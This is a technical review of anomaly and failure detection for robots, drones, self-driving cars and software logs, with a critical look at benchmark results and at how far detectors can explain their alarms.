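Staged or simulated faults are common in this research because real ones are rare and dangerous. For the *ALFA* dataset, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) staged faults in real flight. They flew a model plane with a two-metre wingspan on autopilot, and cut its engine or jammed a control surface by radio while a safety pilot stood by. *UAV-SEAD* (2026), a newer drone dataset, calls ALFA the most commonly used dataset for drone anomalies.

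ALFA has 47 processed flights, with 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes after a fault. The paper's abstract reports 23 engine failures and 24 control-surface faults, and later papers repeat these numbers. However, the paper's list of flights has 23 engine failures, 14 control-surface faults and 10 flights with no fault. The recordings last about 16 seconds on average after an engine failure, so a detector has little time to react. Keipour and colleagues recommend reporting the longest detection delay as well as the average, because one late alarm can lead to the loss of the aircraft.

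*Transformer-Based Anomaly Detection for Mobile Robots* (Villaboni, Bazzani et al., 2025) tests Sentinel as an anomaly detector. Sentinel is a transformer, a network that weighs each part of its input against the other parts. It splits a window of 100 time steps into overlapping patches, then its encoder models relationships between sensors and its decoder models relationships over time. Sentinel was designed for forecasting, but the paper uses it to reconstruct windows and scores each one by its mean squared reconstruction error.

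Sentinel averaged an F1 score of 88.62% across five standard datasets, which cover a NASA satellite, the Curiosity rover, a water treatment plant and two collections of computer servers. TimesNet, the best of the four methods compared with it, averaged 86.23%.

| Dataset | Sentinel | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|
| Servers (SMD) | 89.16 | 85.81 |
| Curiosity rover (MSL) | 81.31 | 85.15 |
| NASA satellite (SMAP) | 81.92 | 70.85 |
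| Water treatment plant (SWaT) | 94.72 | 92.10 |
| eBay servers (PSM) | 96.72 | 97.24 |

Nearly all of Sentinel's lead comes from the satellite dataset. On the other four together, it is ahead by only 0.4 points. Villaboni and colleagues also tried up to 96 combinations of layer count and model size and kept the best one for each dataset. If they chose by test score, the results are too optimistic. The standard datasets and the way researchers compute F1 on them also have problems.

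None of these figures comes from a drone. The paper's abstract says Sentinel detects anomalies well on ALFA, but the study reports no detection score for that dataset. Its ALFA analysis examines how the network's attention changes after an engine failure.

Wang and colleagues give ALFA scores for 12 detectors. Their own system, TGTV, reached an F1 of 0.920 on four-second windows. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and is not a neural network, reached 0.880, and an LSTM-based VAE reached only 0.606. The study used labelled flights for training, which helps methods like LightGBM that learn directly from examples of faults. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well they would detect a new kind of fault.

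TGTV's own result also needs some caution. Removing any one of three components lowered its F1 to between 0.53 and 0.55, below all 11 methods it was compared with. A plain LSTM scored 0.879, and it is odd that TGTV with most of its parts intact did so much worse than a simple network.

Results from a working robot are more modest. In *The Applicability of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Failure Prediction*, Rhijnsburger (2025) applied OmniAnomaly, another VAE-based detector, to a robot that clears manure from cow barns. The robot slips on wet floors, bumps into cows and sometimes loses track of its position until a person comes to help. The detector predicted these breakdowns with an F1 between 0.64 and 0.76 on three datasets. OmniAnomaly's developers had reported an average of 0.86 on standard datasets. The biggest improvement came from giving the network the differences between commanded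 and actual values, so the choice of features still mattered.

### Cars and robots with learned policies

In many newer robots, a neural network called a learned policy turns camera images and joint positions into actions. These robots can fail with all their hardware intact when a situation is unlike the policy's training data.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, a system for self-driving cars that trains an autoencoder on camera images from normal driving in a simulator. If the reconstruction error rises, the road no longer looks like the training roads, and the car may be about to leave its lane. An alarm at this point could give a driver time to take over.

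Image error is a crude measure of danger, though. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. If dusk changes every pixel by 0.1, the mean squared error rises by 0.01. A missing lane marking that changes 1% of the pixels by 0.5 raises it by only 0.0025, but is probably more dangerous.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for robot arms that learns only from successful runs. They tested several scores, and the most consistent one uses a network trained to turn observations from successful demonstrations into standard Gaussian noise. The network turns familiar observations into typical noise, but unfamiliar ones tend to land far from the centre of the distribution. The score is the squared distance from that centre.

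FAIL-Detect uses a threshold that changes during the task. It averages the scores of successful runs at each moment, then uses a second group of successful runs to measure how far scores can rise above this average. It sets the threshold so that about 95% of successful runs should stay below it from start to finish. This applies conformal prediction, a method for setting error limits from held-out data. The threshold limits false alarms per run, which is more useful to an operator than a limit per window because a long run contains many windows, each of which could raise a false alarm.

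The 95% guarantee holds only if there are enough calibration runs and they resemble the new ones. In one test on a real robot, Xu and colleagues had only 13 successful runs to set the width of the band. Even if the threshold equals the highest score among those 13 runs, the next successful run has about a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of exceeding it. When they changed the starting conditions, for example by crumpling a towel that the robot had to fold, some detectors flagged nearly every run. Many of the successful runs under those conditions were slow or jerky, so the alarms on them counted as false only because the robot finished the job.

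Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. Both figures use whichever score did best in each test, but an engineer would have to choose a score in advance.

FAIL-Detect's average alarm came before a successful run normally finishes. An earlier detector, STAC, raised alarms much later. In a task where the robot puts a square nut on a peg, successful runs took 151 time steps on average, but STAC raised its alarms at step 352. Giving STAC a threshold that changes over time moved the alarms to step 119. STAC also has to generate 256 action sequences at every step, which took 1.45 seconds, compared with about 0.04 seconds to compute FAIL-Detect's score.

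Later work looks inside the policy itself. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, monitor vision-language-action models, which are large policies that also take written instructions. They calculate two scores:

- The Mahalanobis distance (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*) measures how far the values *f* in the policy's last hidden layer are from their mean *μ* in the training data, relative to their covariance Σ.
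- Action consistency measures how much the policy changes its mind. The policy plans a series of movements, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The score is the disagreement in the overlap, divided by how far the robot is moving and smoothed over time.

The hidden-layer score detects robots that keep retrying the same movement, and the consistency score detects jerky motion. An alarm from either score counts as a detection.

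Seligmann and colleagues ran two policies on six real tasks, with about 80 runs for each. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was between 0.86 and 1.00 for one policy and between 0.63 and 0.96 for the other. This measure rises with the share of runs that fail, so the second policy is not necessarily harder to monitor. They also measured delay as the fraction of a run that passes before the alarm, counting a missed failure as 1. The average delay over thresholds ranged from 0.08 for stacking blocks to 0.49 for handling cups. The detector can miss a robot that stops smoothly or carries out the wrong instruction, because its plans and hidden layer may both look normal.

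*Progress Probes P²* (2026) also describes a monitor that reads a policy's internal values and needs no labelled failures, with an AUC of 0.909 on 600 simulated runs. Labels may still help detect failures early. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a monitor trained on the moments before labelled failures, which improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. On unfamiliar tasks, its limits on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for the other monitors, so a conformal threshold can become unreliable when the task changes.

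### What the networks cost

| Detector | Data | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| HMM for the boat | 1 normal run | About 5 ms per window |
| Robot-feeding VAE | 1,203 normal runs, plus those of seven test users | Fast enough for 20 checks a second |
| Progress-based VAE | Usually a few hundred unlabelled runs, plus 1 to 4 labelled ones | Minutes of training on a laptop, then a few ms per check |
| FAIL-Detect | The policy's demonstrations, plus 17 to 989 successful runs for the threshold | About 40 ms per step on a graphics processor |
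| VLA-FAIL | The policy's fine-tuning data, plus calibration runs | About an hour of preparation, then 1 to 3 ms per plan |

Most robots have enough computing power to run these networks. Collecting the training data is harder, especially for a new robot that has completed only a handful of runs. With so little data, an HMM has the advantage, provided the task is repetitive.

Neural networks are also harder to tune, a less obvious drawback. An HMM needs a window length and a number of states, and an engineer can choose the number of states from normal data alone. A network needs a window length too, along with the number of layers, the size of each layer, the learning rate and the size of the bottleneck. Reconstruction error on normal data is a poor guide to these choices, because a network that copies every input, including anomalies, has the lowest error. Comparing configurations by F1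 requires labelled anomalies, and engineers often use these methods because they have no labels.

A robot with a learned policy avoids some of this effort, since its developers have already trained a large network on the task. VLA-FAIL computes a distance from that network's features, using only a mean and a covariance matrix for each position in the plan. These take three minutes to calculate once the features are ready. Seligmann and colleagues compared this distance with two learned scores, including the one Xu and colleagues found most consistent. Neither learned score did better on average when given the same features.

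## How are anomalies found in software logs and call sequences?

The networks in the previous section mostly score the difference between a predicted reading and the real one. Events such as "read file" and "run tests" have no numerical difference, so a detector for event logs has to work with which events occur, how often and in what order.

### Short sequences of system calls

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes an early anomaly detector for system-call sequences, built to find break-ins on Unix computers. A program's code is fixed, so it tends to make its system calls in the same short sequences, even if no two complete runs are alike. The detector collects these sequences from normal runs, then measures how much of a new run doesn't match them.

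The paper uses eight calls as an example of normal behaviour: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. (The call mmap maps a file into memory, and getrlimit returns how much of a resource the program may use.) The table shows the three-call windows from this run and from a second run in which the fourth and fifth calls are swapped.

| Window | Normal run | Run with the swap | Seen in the normal run? |
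|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, mmap | open, read, mmap | Yes |
| 2 | read, mmap, mmap | read, mmap, open | No |
| 3 | mmap, mmap, open | mmap, open, mmap | No |
| 4 | mmap, open, getrlimit | open, mmap, getrlimit | No |
| 5 | open, getrlimit, mmap | mmap, getrlimit, mmap | No |
| 6 | getrlimit, mmap, close | getrlimit, mmap, close | Yes |

One swap produces four unseen windows out of six. A detector that only counted calls would miss the swap, because both runs contain each call the same number of times. A swap affects more windows when the windows are longer, since a swap in the middle of a long run changes up to *w* + 1 windows of length *w*.

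The 1996 detector stores pairs of calls instead of whole windows. With windows of three, it records which calls come one step and two steps after each call. Six of the 13 pairs in the swapped run never occur in the normal run. Checking pairs is slightly looser than checking whole windows, because an unseen window passes if each of its pairs occurs somewhere in the normal run. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji switched to whole windows in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998).

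Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 test messages to cover as many normal uses as possible, and sendmail made over 1.5 million system calls in response. With windows of six, the database held only about 1,500 pairs, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. The next table shows how many pairs in other runs were missing from the database.

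| Run | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|
| Attack that appends an email to a protected file | 4.1% |
| Attack that overflows a buffer, four runs | 1.5–4.2% |
| Attack through an old "decode" address | 0.3% |
| Accidental loop of forwarded mail | 1.8% |
| Ten normal runs of other programs | 4.8–32.1% |

The accidental forwarding loop scored higher than the "decode" attack, so any threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the loop. Forrest and colleagues did not choose a threshold or test the detector on a busy mail server, so its false positive rate is unknown.

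The method also ignores the arguments of each call, so it can't distinguish opening a private key from opening a photo. Forrest and colleagues expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with someone else's password. Attackers who know the normal sequences can also arrange their calls to match them, which is called a mimicry attack.

### Call patterns in self-driving software

A self-driving car's computer has little capacity to spare, and its software changes often. A detector for it should therefore be cheap to run and quick to retrain. Cheng, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-IF*, meet these requirements by reducing each run to a few numbers, which they call invocation features (the "IF" in the name). The detector works as follows:

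1. For each length *k*, list every distinct sequence of *k* consecutive calls in the normal runs.
2. Count how many sequences of that length in a new run are on the list, and divide by the number of calls in the run.
3. Give the results for a few chosen lengths to a one-class support vector machine trained on the normal runs.

For the normal eight-call run above, the values for lengths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.875 and 0.75. For the run with the swap, they are 1, 0.625 and 0.25.

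Cheng and colleagues tested this on Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. They recorded the calls made by the component that works out the car's position and split them into one-second traces of about 1,300 calls each. They then made more recordings while a malicious program sent data to a remote server and tried to crash other services.

| Pattern lengths | Attack traces flagged | Normal traces flagged |
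|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 75.0% |
| 1 and 8 | 100% | 0.4% |

Using only sequences of length 8 is useless here because normal software keeps producing long sequences that were not in the training runs. Combining lengths 8 and 1 removed nearly all the false alarms. On the component that supplies the map, combining lengths 1, 2 and 5 flagged every attack trace and 0.7% of the normal ones.

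Each of those two false positive rates reflects a single false alarm, the first among about 240 normal traces and the second among about 150. At one trace per second, one false alarm in 240 traces would still mean 15 an hour. The results are probably too optimistic, because all the attack traces came from the same malicious program and Cheng and colleagues chose the pattern lengths by trying 247 combinations on the test traces. On ADFA-LD, a public dataset in which attacks look more like normal use, the best combination caught 83.6% of attacks but flagged 18.9% of normal traces.

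### Measuring robot software without its source code

People who test a robot do not always have its source code, and writing rules for safe behaviour takes a lot of expertise. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, tried to find unsafe behaviour from how the software uses the computer. They compared three monitors:

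- A process monitor samples processor time and memory use throughout the run.
- Memcheck, an existing debugging tool, tracks how the program accesses memory.
- SignalSeer, which the team wrote, counts low-level events such as executed instructions and writes to memory. It also records the lowest and highest memory addresses involved.

A clustering algorithm first groups the nominal runs. The detector then divides a new run's distance from each cluster's centre by the average distance of that cluster's members from the centre, and takes the lowest result as the anomaly score. If there were only one cluster and its members averaged 10 units from the centre, a run 30 units away would score 3. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at 1, which is strict because some nominal runs in a cluster are bound to be further from the centre than average.

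They tested two robots in simulation, their own research system BenchMark Bot and the commercial warehouse robot Fetch, which had to move its arm around imaginary obstacles. To provoke faults, they replayed recorded messages with some values replaced by extreme or invalid ones. They counted a run as unsafe if it crashed or broke handwritten rules based on the robot's documentation, such as a speed limit for a joint.

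| Monitor | BenchMark Bot: recall | BenchMark Bot: precision | Fetch: recall | Fetch: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process monitor | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Memcheck | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| SignalSeer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Crashes only | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

SignalSeer found half of the unsafe runs on Fetch, about eight times as many as a check for crashes found. It could easily have missed the rest if their faults were only in the data, because a robot arm that exceeds its speed limit may execute the same instructions as one that stays within it.

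Some apparent false alarms pointed to real faults. Memcheck flagged runs of BenchMark Bot that broke no rule, and Katz and colleagues found that the invalid map values in those runs could corrupt the robot's memory without crashing it. The rules also had errors, such as one that required at least five messages a second from a component programmed to send one. Katz and colleagues recommend the method for testing rather than for robots in use, because the monitoring can slow the software and cause timing errors.

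### Predicting the next log message

Log messages are harder to compare than system calls because their text varies. "Took 10 seconds to build instance" and "Took 12 seconds to build instance" report the same event. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) therefore converts the log into a sequence of templates, one per message. Both of these messages become "Took * seconds to build instance", and the numbers are stored separately.

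DeepLog trains an LSTM on normal logs to predict the next log template from the last ten. Often more than one template would be normal. For example, after trying to connect to another computer, a program might report "Waiting for * to respond" or "Connected to *". DeepLog therefore accepts any of the *g* most probable templates and flags any other as an anomaly.

The main test used logs from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which stores data in blocks across many computers. All the messages about one block form a session, and DeepLog flags the session if it flags any message in it. With *g* = 5, DeepLog accepted 99.8% of normal messages, but a session has about 19 messages, so about 4% of normal sessions would still raise an alarm if the errors were spread evenly. Du and colleagues used *g* = 9, although the log has only 29 templates.

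DeepLog trained on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1% of the data, and reached an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.79 for an older method based on message counts. A simple table of which message template tends to follow which reached 0.94, so most of the improvement came from using the order of messages and little from the neural network.

### Deep and simple detectors compared

HDFS became a standard benchmark, but it is too repetitive to show whether a neural network is worth the added complexity. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found only 589 distinct combinations of message counts among the 575,061 sessions in HDFS. When they split the sessions randomly, 99.95% of the test sessions had a combination also found in the training data. Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026), in *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*,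 point out that even session length is a good detector on HDFS.

Xiao and colleagues also ran two harder tests. For HDFS, they kept sessions with the same counts on the same side of the train–test split, so every combination of counts in the test data was new. For logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer (BGL), they trained on the first 70% and tested on the rest. All the detectors learned from labelled examples. The table shows their average precision, which approximates the area under the precision–recall curve.

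| Detector | HDFS, random split | HDFS, new combinations | BGL, random split | BGL, later logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message counts, logistic regression | 0.991 | 0.867 | 0.987 | 0.277 |
| Message counts, decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.998 | 0.448 |
| Message order, LSTM | 0.999 | 0.627 | 0.946 | 0.236 |
| Words in messages, decision trees (XGBoost) | 1.000 | 0.624 | 0.992 | 0.676 |

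The simplest detector did best on new HDFS combinations, although the results varied a lot between splits. It also trained in under 3 seconds, compared with about 5 minutes for the LSTM. On the later BGL logs, the detector that used words did clearly better than the others. Of the 2,746 templates in those logs, 1,222 first appeared in the test period. The count and order detectors treated them all as the same unknown event, even though new messages often contain familiar words.

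The LSTM in this comparison was small, and much larger models can do better. *LogCDM* (2026) compares a compact detector with LogLLM, which is built on large language models and is about 1,000 times the compact detector's size. On HDFS, LogLLM's F1 was only 0.013 higher. On logs from Thunderbird, another supercomputer, LogLLM's F1 was 0.966 and the compact detector's was 0.850.

A general-purpose language model has less of an advantage. *TriCalRAG* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.698 for a new implementation of DeepLog and 0.560 and 0.644 for two language models, but these figures are not comparable because DeepLog's score covers only anomalies, while the language models' scores average the F1 for anomalies with the F1 for normal cases. DeepLog's score would be about 0.60 if it were averaged the same way, which is between the scores of the two language models. Half of the test cases were anomalies,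 so a detector that flagged everything would have had an anomaly F1 of 0.667.

An engineer therefore has no safe default method, especially without labels. Nyyssölä and colleagues tested four fast detectors, one of which just counts terms absent from its training data, on seven datasets. The average F1 ranged from 0.276 on the hardest dataset to 0.884 on the easiest, even with thresholds chosen using the labels. Converting messages to templates helped on some datasets and hurt on others. Removing anomalies from the training data helped more consistently, raising the average F1 from 0.557 to 0.653.

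Neural networks seem to be better at finding contextual anomalies, such as an ordinary message at the wrong point in a sequence. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) compares two deep-learning detectors, including DeepLog, with three simpler ones. Only the deep-learning detectors found contextual anomalies reliably. New templates were the easiest anomalies for unsupervised methods to find, which makes sense because a list of known templates is enough to detect them.

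### What event order and telemetry each miss

Suppose the parcel robot normally scans a recipient's code and then unlocks its lid. The table shows two invented faults, each visible in only one kind of trace.

| Fault | Event log | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| A software bug makes the robot unlock the lid before scanning the code | "Unlock lid" comes before "scan code" | Normal speed and torque |
| A cable catches on a wheel | The usual events in the usual order | Torque of 5.6 N·m instead of about 2.0 |

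*DistAD* (Kong, Ai and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that measurements such as processor and memory use cannot reveal faults that leave performance unchanged. Its own detector tracks the share of time each component of the program takes, but this requires adding recording code, which slows the program down.

Event logs usually also contain some measurements, in timestamps and the numbers inside messages. DeepLog uses these in a second check, where a separate LSTM for each template predicts the numbers in the next message and the time since the previous one. Du and colleagues tested this by slowing down the network at two points while a cloud system was creating virtual machines. DeepLog detected both slowdowns from the times and values, which a check of message order alone would have ignored.

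## Can a detector show why it raised an alarm?

In the previous section's example, DeepLog's alarm about the slowed cloud system identified the log message that had arrived late. That would have shown an engineer where to look, but not why the message was late. The researchers knew the network was the cause only because they had slowed it down themselves.

An operator may have several questions about an alarm. The table gives the answers for the parcel robot whose wheel hit a cable.

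| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which variable triggered the alarm, and when? | Motor torque, at 10:00:04 |
| Which rule did the robot break? | Torque stays below 3 N·m on a flat floor |
| What caused the fault? | A cable caught on a wheel |

A detector can often identify the abnormal variable and the broken rule from the trace alone. These don't establish the cause, because a worn bearing or a child pulling on the robot could produce the same torque and break the same rule. The operator needs to know the cause to decide what to do. *PUPAE* (2024), which presents a method for explaining anomalies in measurements, gives the example of an oil refinery, where an anomaly might require a hydraulic engineer or just an intern with a new sensor battery.

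### Splitting the score by variable

In their work on a factory robot, Castellini and colleagues split the HMM detector's score, the squared Hellinger distance, into separate terms for each variable. Without covariances between different variables, one minus the squared distance is a product:

1 − *H*² = Πᵢ *S*ᵢ · *M*ᵢ

For a variable with nominal mean *μ* and variance *v*, and with mean *μ*′ and variance *v*′ in the window, the two terms are:

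- Spread: *S* = √2 · (*v* · *v*′)^(1/4) / (*v* + *v*′)^(1/2)
- Mean: *M* = exp[−(*μ* − *μ*′)² / (4(*v* + *v*′))]

Both terms are 1 if the window matches the nominal distribution, and they fall towards 0 as it departs. (The paper's final formula leaves out the "1 −".)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so it can be divided among the variables. Suppose a boat's speed rises from 1.0 to 1.6 with a variance of 0.04, as in the earlier one-variable example. Its average heading stays the same, but the heading's variance rises from 0.04 to 0.16.

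| Variable | Spread term | Mean term | −ln(spread × mean) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 0.325 | 1.125 | 91% |
| Heading | 0.894 | 1 | 0.112 | 9% |
| Both | 0.894 | 0.325 | 1.237 | 100% |

The product is 0.29, so the squared distance is 0.71, and speed supplies about 91% of the product's logarithm. Speed could have the larger share even if the fault were in the steering. For example, a faulty rudder might make the boat weave, and its controller might add power to keep to the schedule. An operator who relied on the shares would probably check the motors first.

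Castellini and colleagues tested the split on a wheeled robot in a research laboratory with a production line. The six variables were the robot's two position coordinates, its orientation, and the average distances its lasers measured to the left, ahead and to the right. They trained the detector on two nominal runs of 32 seconds each. In the single test run, the robot behaved normally for 11 seconds and then drove towards a window. The detector had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.88.

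The left and centre laser readings departed from normal first. The right laser followed about two seconds later, and the robot's position about two seconds after that. This order suggests that bad laser readings led the robot off its path. The robot's operators suggested that the readings were probably bad because a curtain had covered the window during the nominal runs but not during the test, so the lasers were measuring distances outside the room. The split pointed to the lasers, but finding the cause required knowing about the curtain.

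This is one anomaly in one run, and Castellini and colleagues tuned the number of states and the window length, so the precision and recall are probably optimistic. The four-second lead is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the window held 20 readings, about four seconds of data, and a variable that normally varies a lot takes longer to stand out. A robot's position changes continually as it drives, so the position term might have lagged behind the lasers even if the robot had left its path for some other reason.

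### Checking against known causes

If researchers know where a fault began, they can measure how often the most unusual variable is the one where it started. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) did this for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants and factories, in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*. They used 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators, taken from attacks on two real water systems and from a simulated chemical process. For each manipulation that a detector caught, they ranked all variables by their prediction error or anomaly score at the moment of the alarm.

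| Detector | Manipulated variable ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecasting, one variable at a time | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD, also one variable at a time | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Earlier researchers reported finding the right variable in eight of ten attacks on one of the water systems, but that dataset contains 32 attacks.

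Much of the difficulty comes from timing. In one attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor made the plant shut down part of its filtering. The error on that sensor was too small to set off an alarm by itself, so the detector reacted more than 100 seconds later, when many other variables had drifted in response. Very early alarms are also hard to explain, because most readings in the window are still normal.

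Fung and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, including SHAP, which estimates each input's influence by varying the inputs and observing the output. At the moment of the alarm, these methods placed the manipulated variable 19–26% of the way down the list on average, compared with 14–19% for ranking the errors. One of them, LEMNA, improved to 8–11% when the window began exactly when the attack did. An operator would not know when the attack began, although an investigator might work it out afterwards.

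The detectors that treat each variable separately did worst, probably because they cannot detect when one variable is merely responding to another. The Hellinger split may have the same weakness because it ignores covariances.

Newer results are not much better. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for 36 attacks on a water treatment plant. In 14 of them, the method's three highest-ranked variables included none of the manipulated ones.

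In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) disconnected disks, cut off servers and killed processes in a cloud storage system while recording 171 measurements. They then ranked the measurements by how much each contributed to the scores of three strong detectors. The rankings were barely better than random at identifying the targeted components. They were worst for disk faults, which affected 4 to 12 measurements on average, and best for simultaneous crashes of storage processes, where most guesses would have been right because about 140 of the 171 measurements were affected.

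Stanzione and colleagues also gave the data to five large language models, with a single prompt and no training on the system. On average, the models named an affected measurement only 1–2% of the time. Telling them that an anomaly was present raised this rate by about 7 percentage points.

A more modest goal is to shorten the list of possible causes an operator has to check. In *Anomaly Detection and Classification to enable Self-Explainability of Autonomous Systems*, Ziesche, Klös and Glesner propose doing this by sorting anomalies into classes with similar causes.

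### Rules that people can read

A detector can also explain an alarm by showing the rule that a run broke. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about order and timing. Take the rule that whenever a robot receives a stop command, its speed must fall below 0.1 m/s within *t* seconds. In temporal logic, this is

□ (stop → ◇[0, *t*] speed < 0.1)

Here □ means "at all times", → means "implies" and ◇[0, *t*] means "at some point in the next *t* seconds".

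An engineer can write the formula and let a program learn *t* from nominal traces. Suppose the robot took 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 seconds to stop in three nominal runs. The smallest *t* that fits all three is 1.7. If the robot later takes 3 seconds, it breaks the rule by 1.3 seconds, a measure that is much easier to understand than a Hellinger distance of 0.71. Other programs search for both the formula and its numbers. Rules can also cover event logs, and TraceAegis uses such rules to check the tool calls of LLM agents.

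The operator now knows that the robot stopped late, but not whether the brakes were worn or the floor was wet. A limit learned from only three runs will probably also cause false alarms.

Language models can write rules as ordinary code. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ARGOS*, describe a system that does this for measurements from cloud computers, such as processor load. It uses language models in three roles. One proposes rules based on labelled data, another repairs coding errors, and a third revises any rule that lowers accuracy on separate validation data. Only the finished code runs in the live system, so the same data always produce the same result. One of the rules, slightly simplified, is:

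```
if value > 1.2 * recent_mean or value < 0.8 * recent_mean:
    alarm = True
```

If a server's recent load averages 50%, the detector raises an alarm when the load goes above 60% or below 40%. An engineer who gets too many false alarms can see which number to change.

The table compares ARGOS's F1 score with that of the best existing detector on each dataset. The full system combines the rules with an existing neural detector.

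| Dataset | Best existing detector | ARGOS, rules only | ARGOS, full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPI (internet companies) | 0.819 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Yahoo | 0.773 | 0.800 | 0.810 |
| Microsoft's AI training platform | 0.724 | 0.936 | 0.929 |

In the full system, some alarms come from the neural detector, without a readable rule to explain them. The rules alone did almost as well on average, and using only them would give an engineer a readable reason for every alarm. But they failed in some cases. On one measurement in the KPI dataset, the rules alone had an F1 of 0.67, while the existing detector had 0.99. All the ARGOS figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Gu and colleagues report the best of five attempts.

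A readable rule may still describe only a symptom. Gu and colleagues describe a training job on 256 graphics processors that stalled because of a network fault. The processors stayed at full load while they waited for each other, so the existing rules missed the stall. Engineers handle such cases by adding a rule that raises an alarm when all processors run at 100% for more than 15 minutes. That rule would catch the next stall, but somebody would still have to trace it to the network.

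To get closer to a cause, engineers can change a robot's inputs and see whether it still fails. Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning Omnivariate Decision Trees for Fault Diagnosis in Robotic Systems*, start with one test that makes the software fail and proceed as follows:

1. Find the input fields that affect the failure.
2. Run tests with widely spread values, and fit a decision tree that separates the failures from the other tests.
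3. Choose new tests where the outcome is least certain, either near the tree's boundary between failure and success or far from anything tested so far.
4. Run those tests, fit the tree again and repeat.

An ordinary decision tree splits on one variable at a time, such as *x* < 5. Hutchison and colleagues also allow splits that compare, add or multiply two variables, because bugs often depend on such relationships. For example, a program may run out of memory when width times height exceeds some limit. For one bug in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, the tree tests whether the flight mode is 2, a roll setting is below 4,500 and the maximum angle is below the roll setting. These conditions closely match the code that programmers changed to fix the bug.

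The method described most of the tested bugs more accurately than an earlier method, with 35–50% fewer tests. It did no better on a bug involving nine variables, and neither method could describe a bug that occurred when a sine and a cosine did not belong to the same angle. The evaluation used short Python imitations of the bugs instead of complete robots. Hutchison and colleagues believe the trees would guide a programmer to the faulty code, but they did not test this with programmers. The method needs a failure that engineers can reproduce many times, so it is more useful for debugging after an alarm than for deciding whether to stop a robot.

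### Attention maps

For every pair of inputs, a transformer calculates an attention weight, which determines how much one input contributes to the network's representation of the other. A map of these weights might therefore show which sensor readings led to an alarm, without a separate explanation method.

Villaboni and colleagues studied such maps in Sentinel, their transformer for telemetry, using flights of the ALFA model plane. For each pair of variables, they compared the attention weights in normal flights with those in flights where the engine failed. They used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the two sets differed, and measured by how much with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Researchers conventionally call a *d* above 0.8 large.

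Ground speed appeared in 147 distinctive attention patterns in the failed flights and 86 in the normal ones. Its link with one component of the commanded velocity had a *d* of 2.14. During failures, attention in part of the network also shifted towards the start of the window.

This comparison requires flights already labelled as engine failures. It describes what those failures have in common, so it can't explain a single alarm whose cause is unknown. Some of the patterns may also be due to chance. With 30 variables and at least 12 segments per window, there are at least 10,800 weights to compare, and about 540 would differ at the 5% level even if engine failure had no effect. Requiring a large *d* removes some of these. Two components of the commanded velocity were also perfectly correlated during failures. A network could get the same information from either one, so the attention on one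 does not show that it mattered more than the other.

Engineers can also read attention weights for a single event. In *Recurrent Neural Network Attention Mechanisms for Interpretable System Log Anomaly Detection* (2018), Brown, Hutchinson and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention to predict each field of a login record from the fields before it. In one record from a staged attack, 49% of the attention weight was on the user's domain when the network predicted the destination computer. That domain is very common in the data, so an analyst learns little from this weight. The network's wrong predictions were more informative, because they showed that both the source and destination computers were unexpected for that login.

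Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are faithful explanations, meaning that they show what determined the output. Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two tests in *Attention is not Explanation*: the weights should agree with other measures of each input's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. In their experiments on text, the weights often failed both tests. Even shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output.

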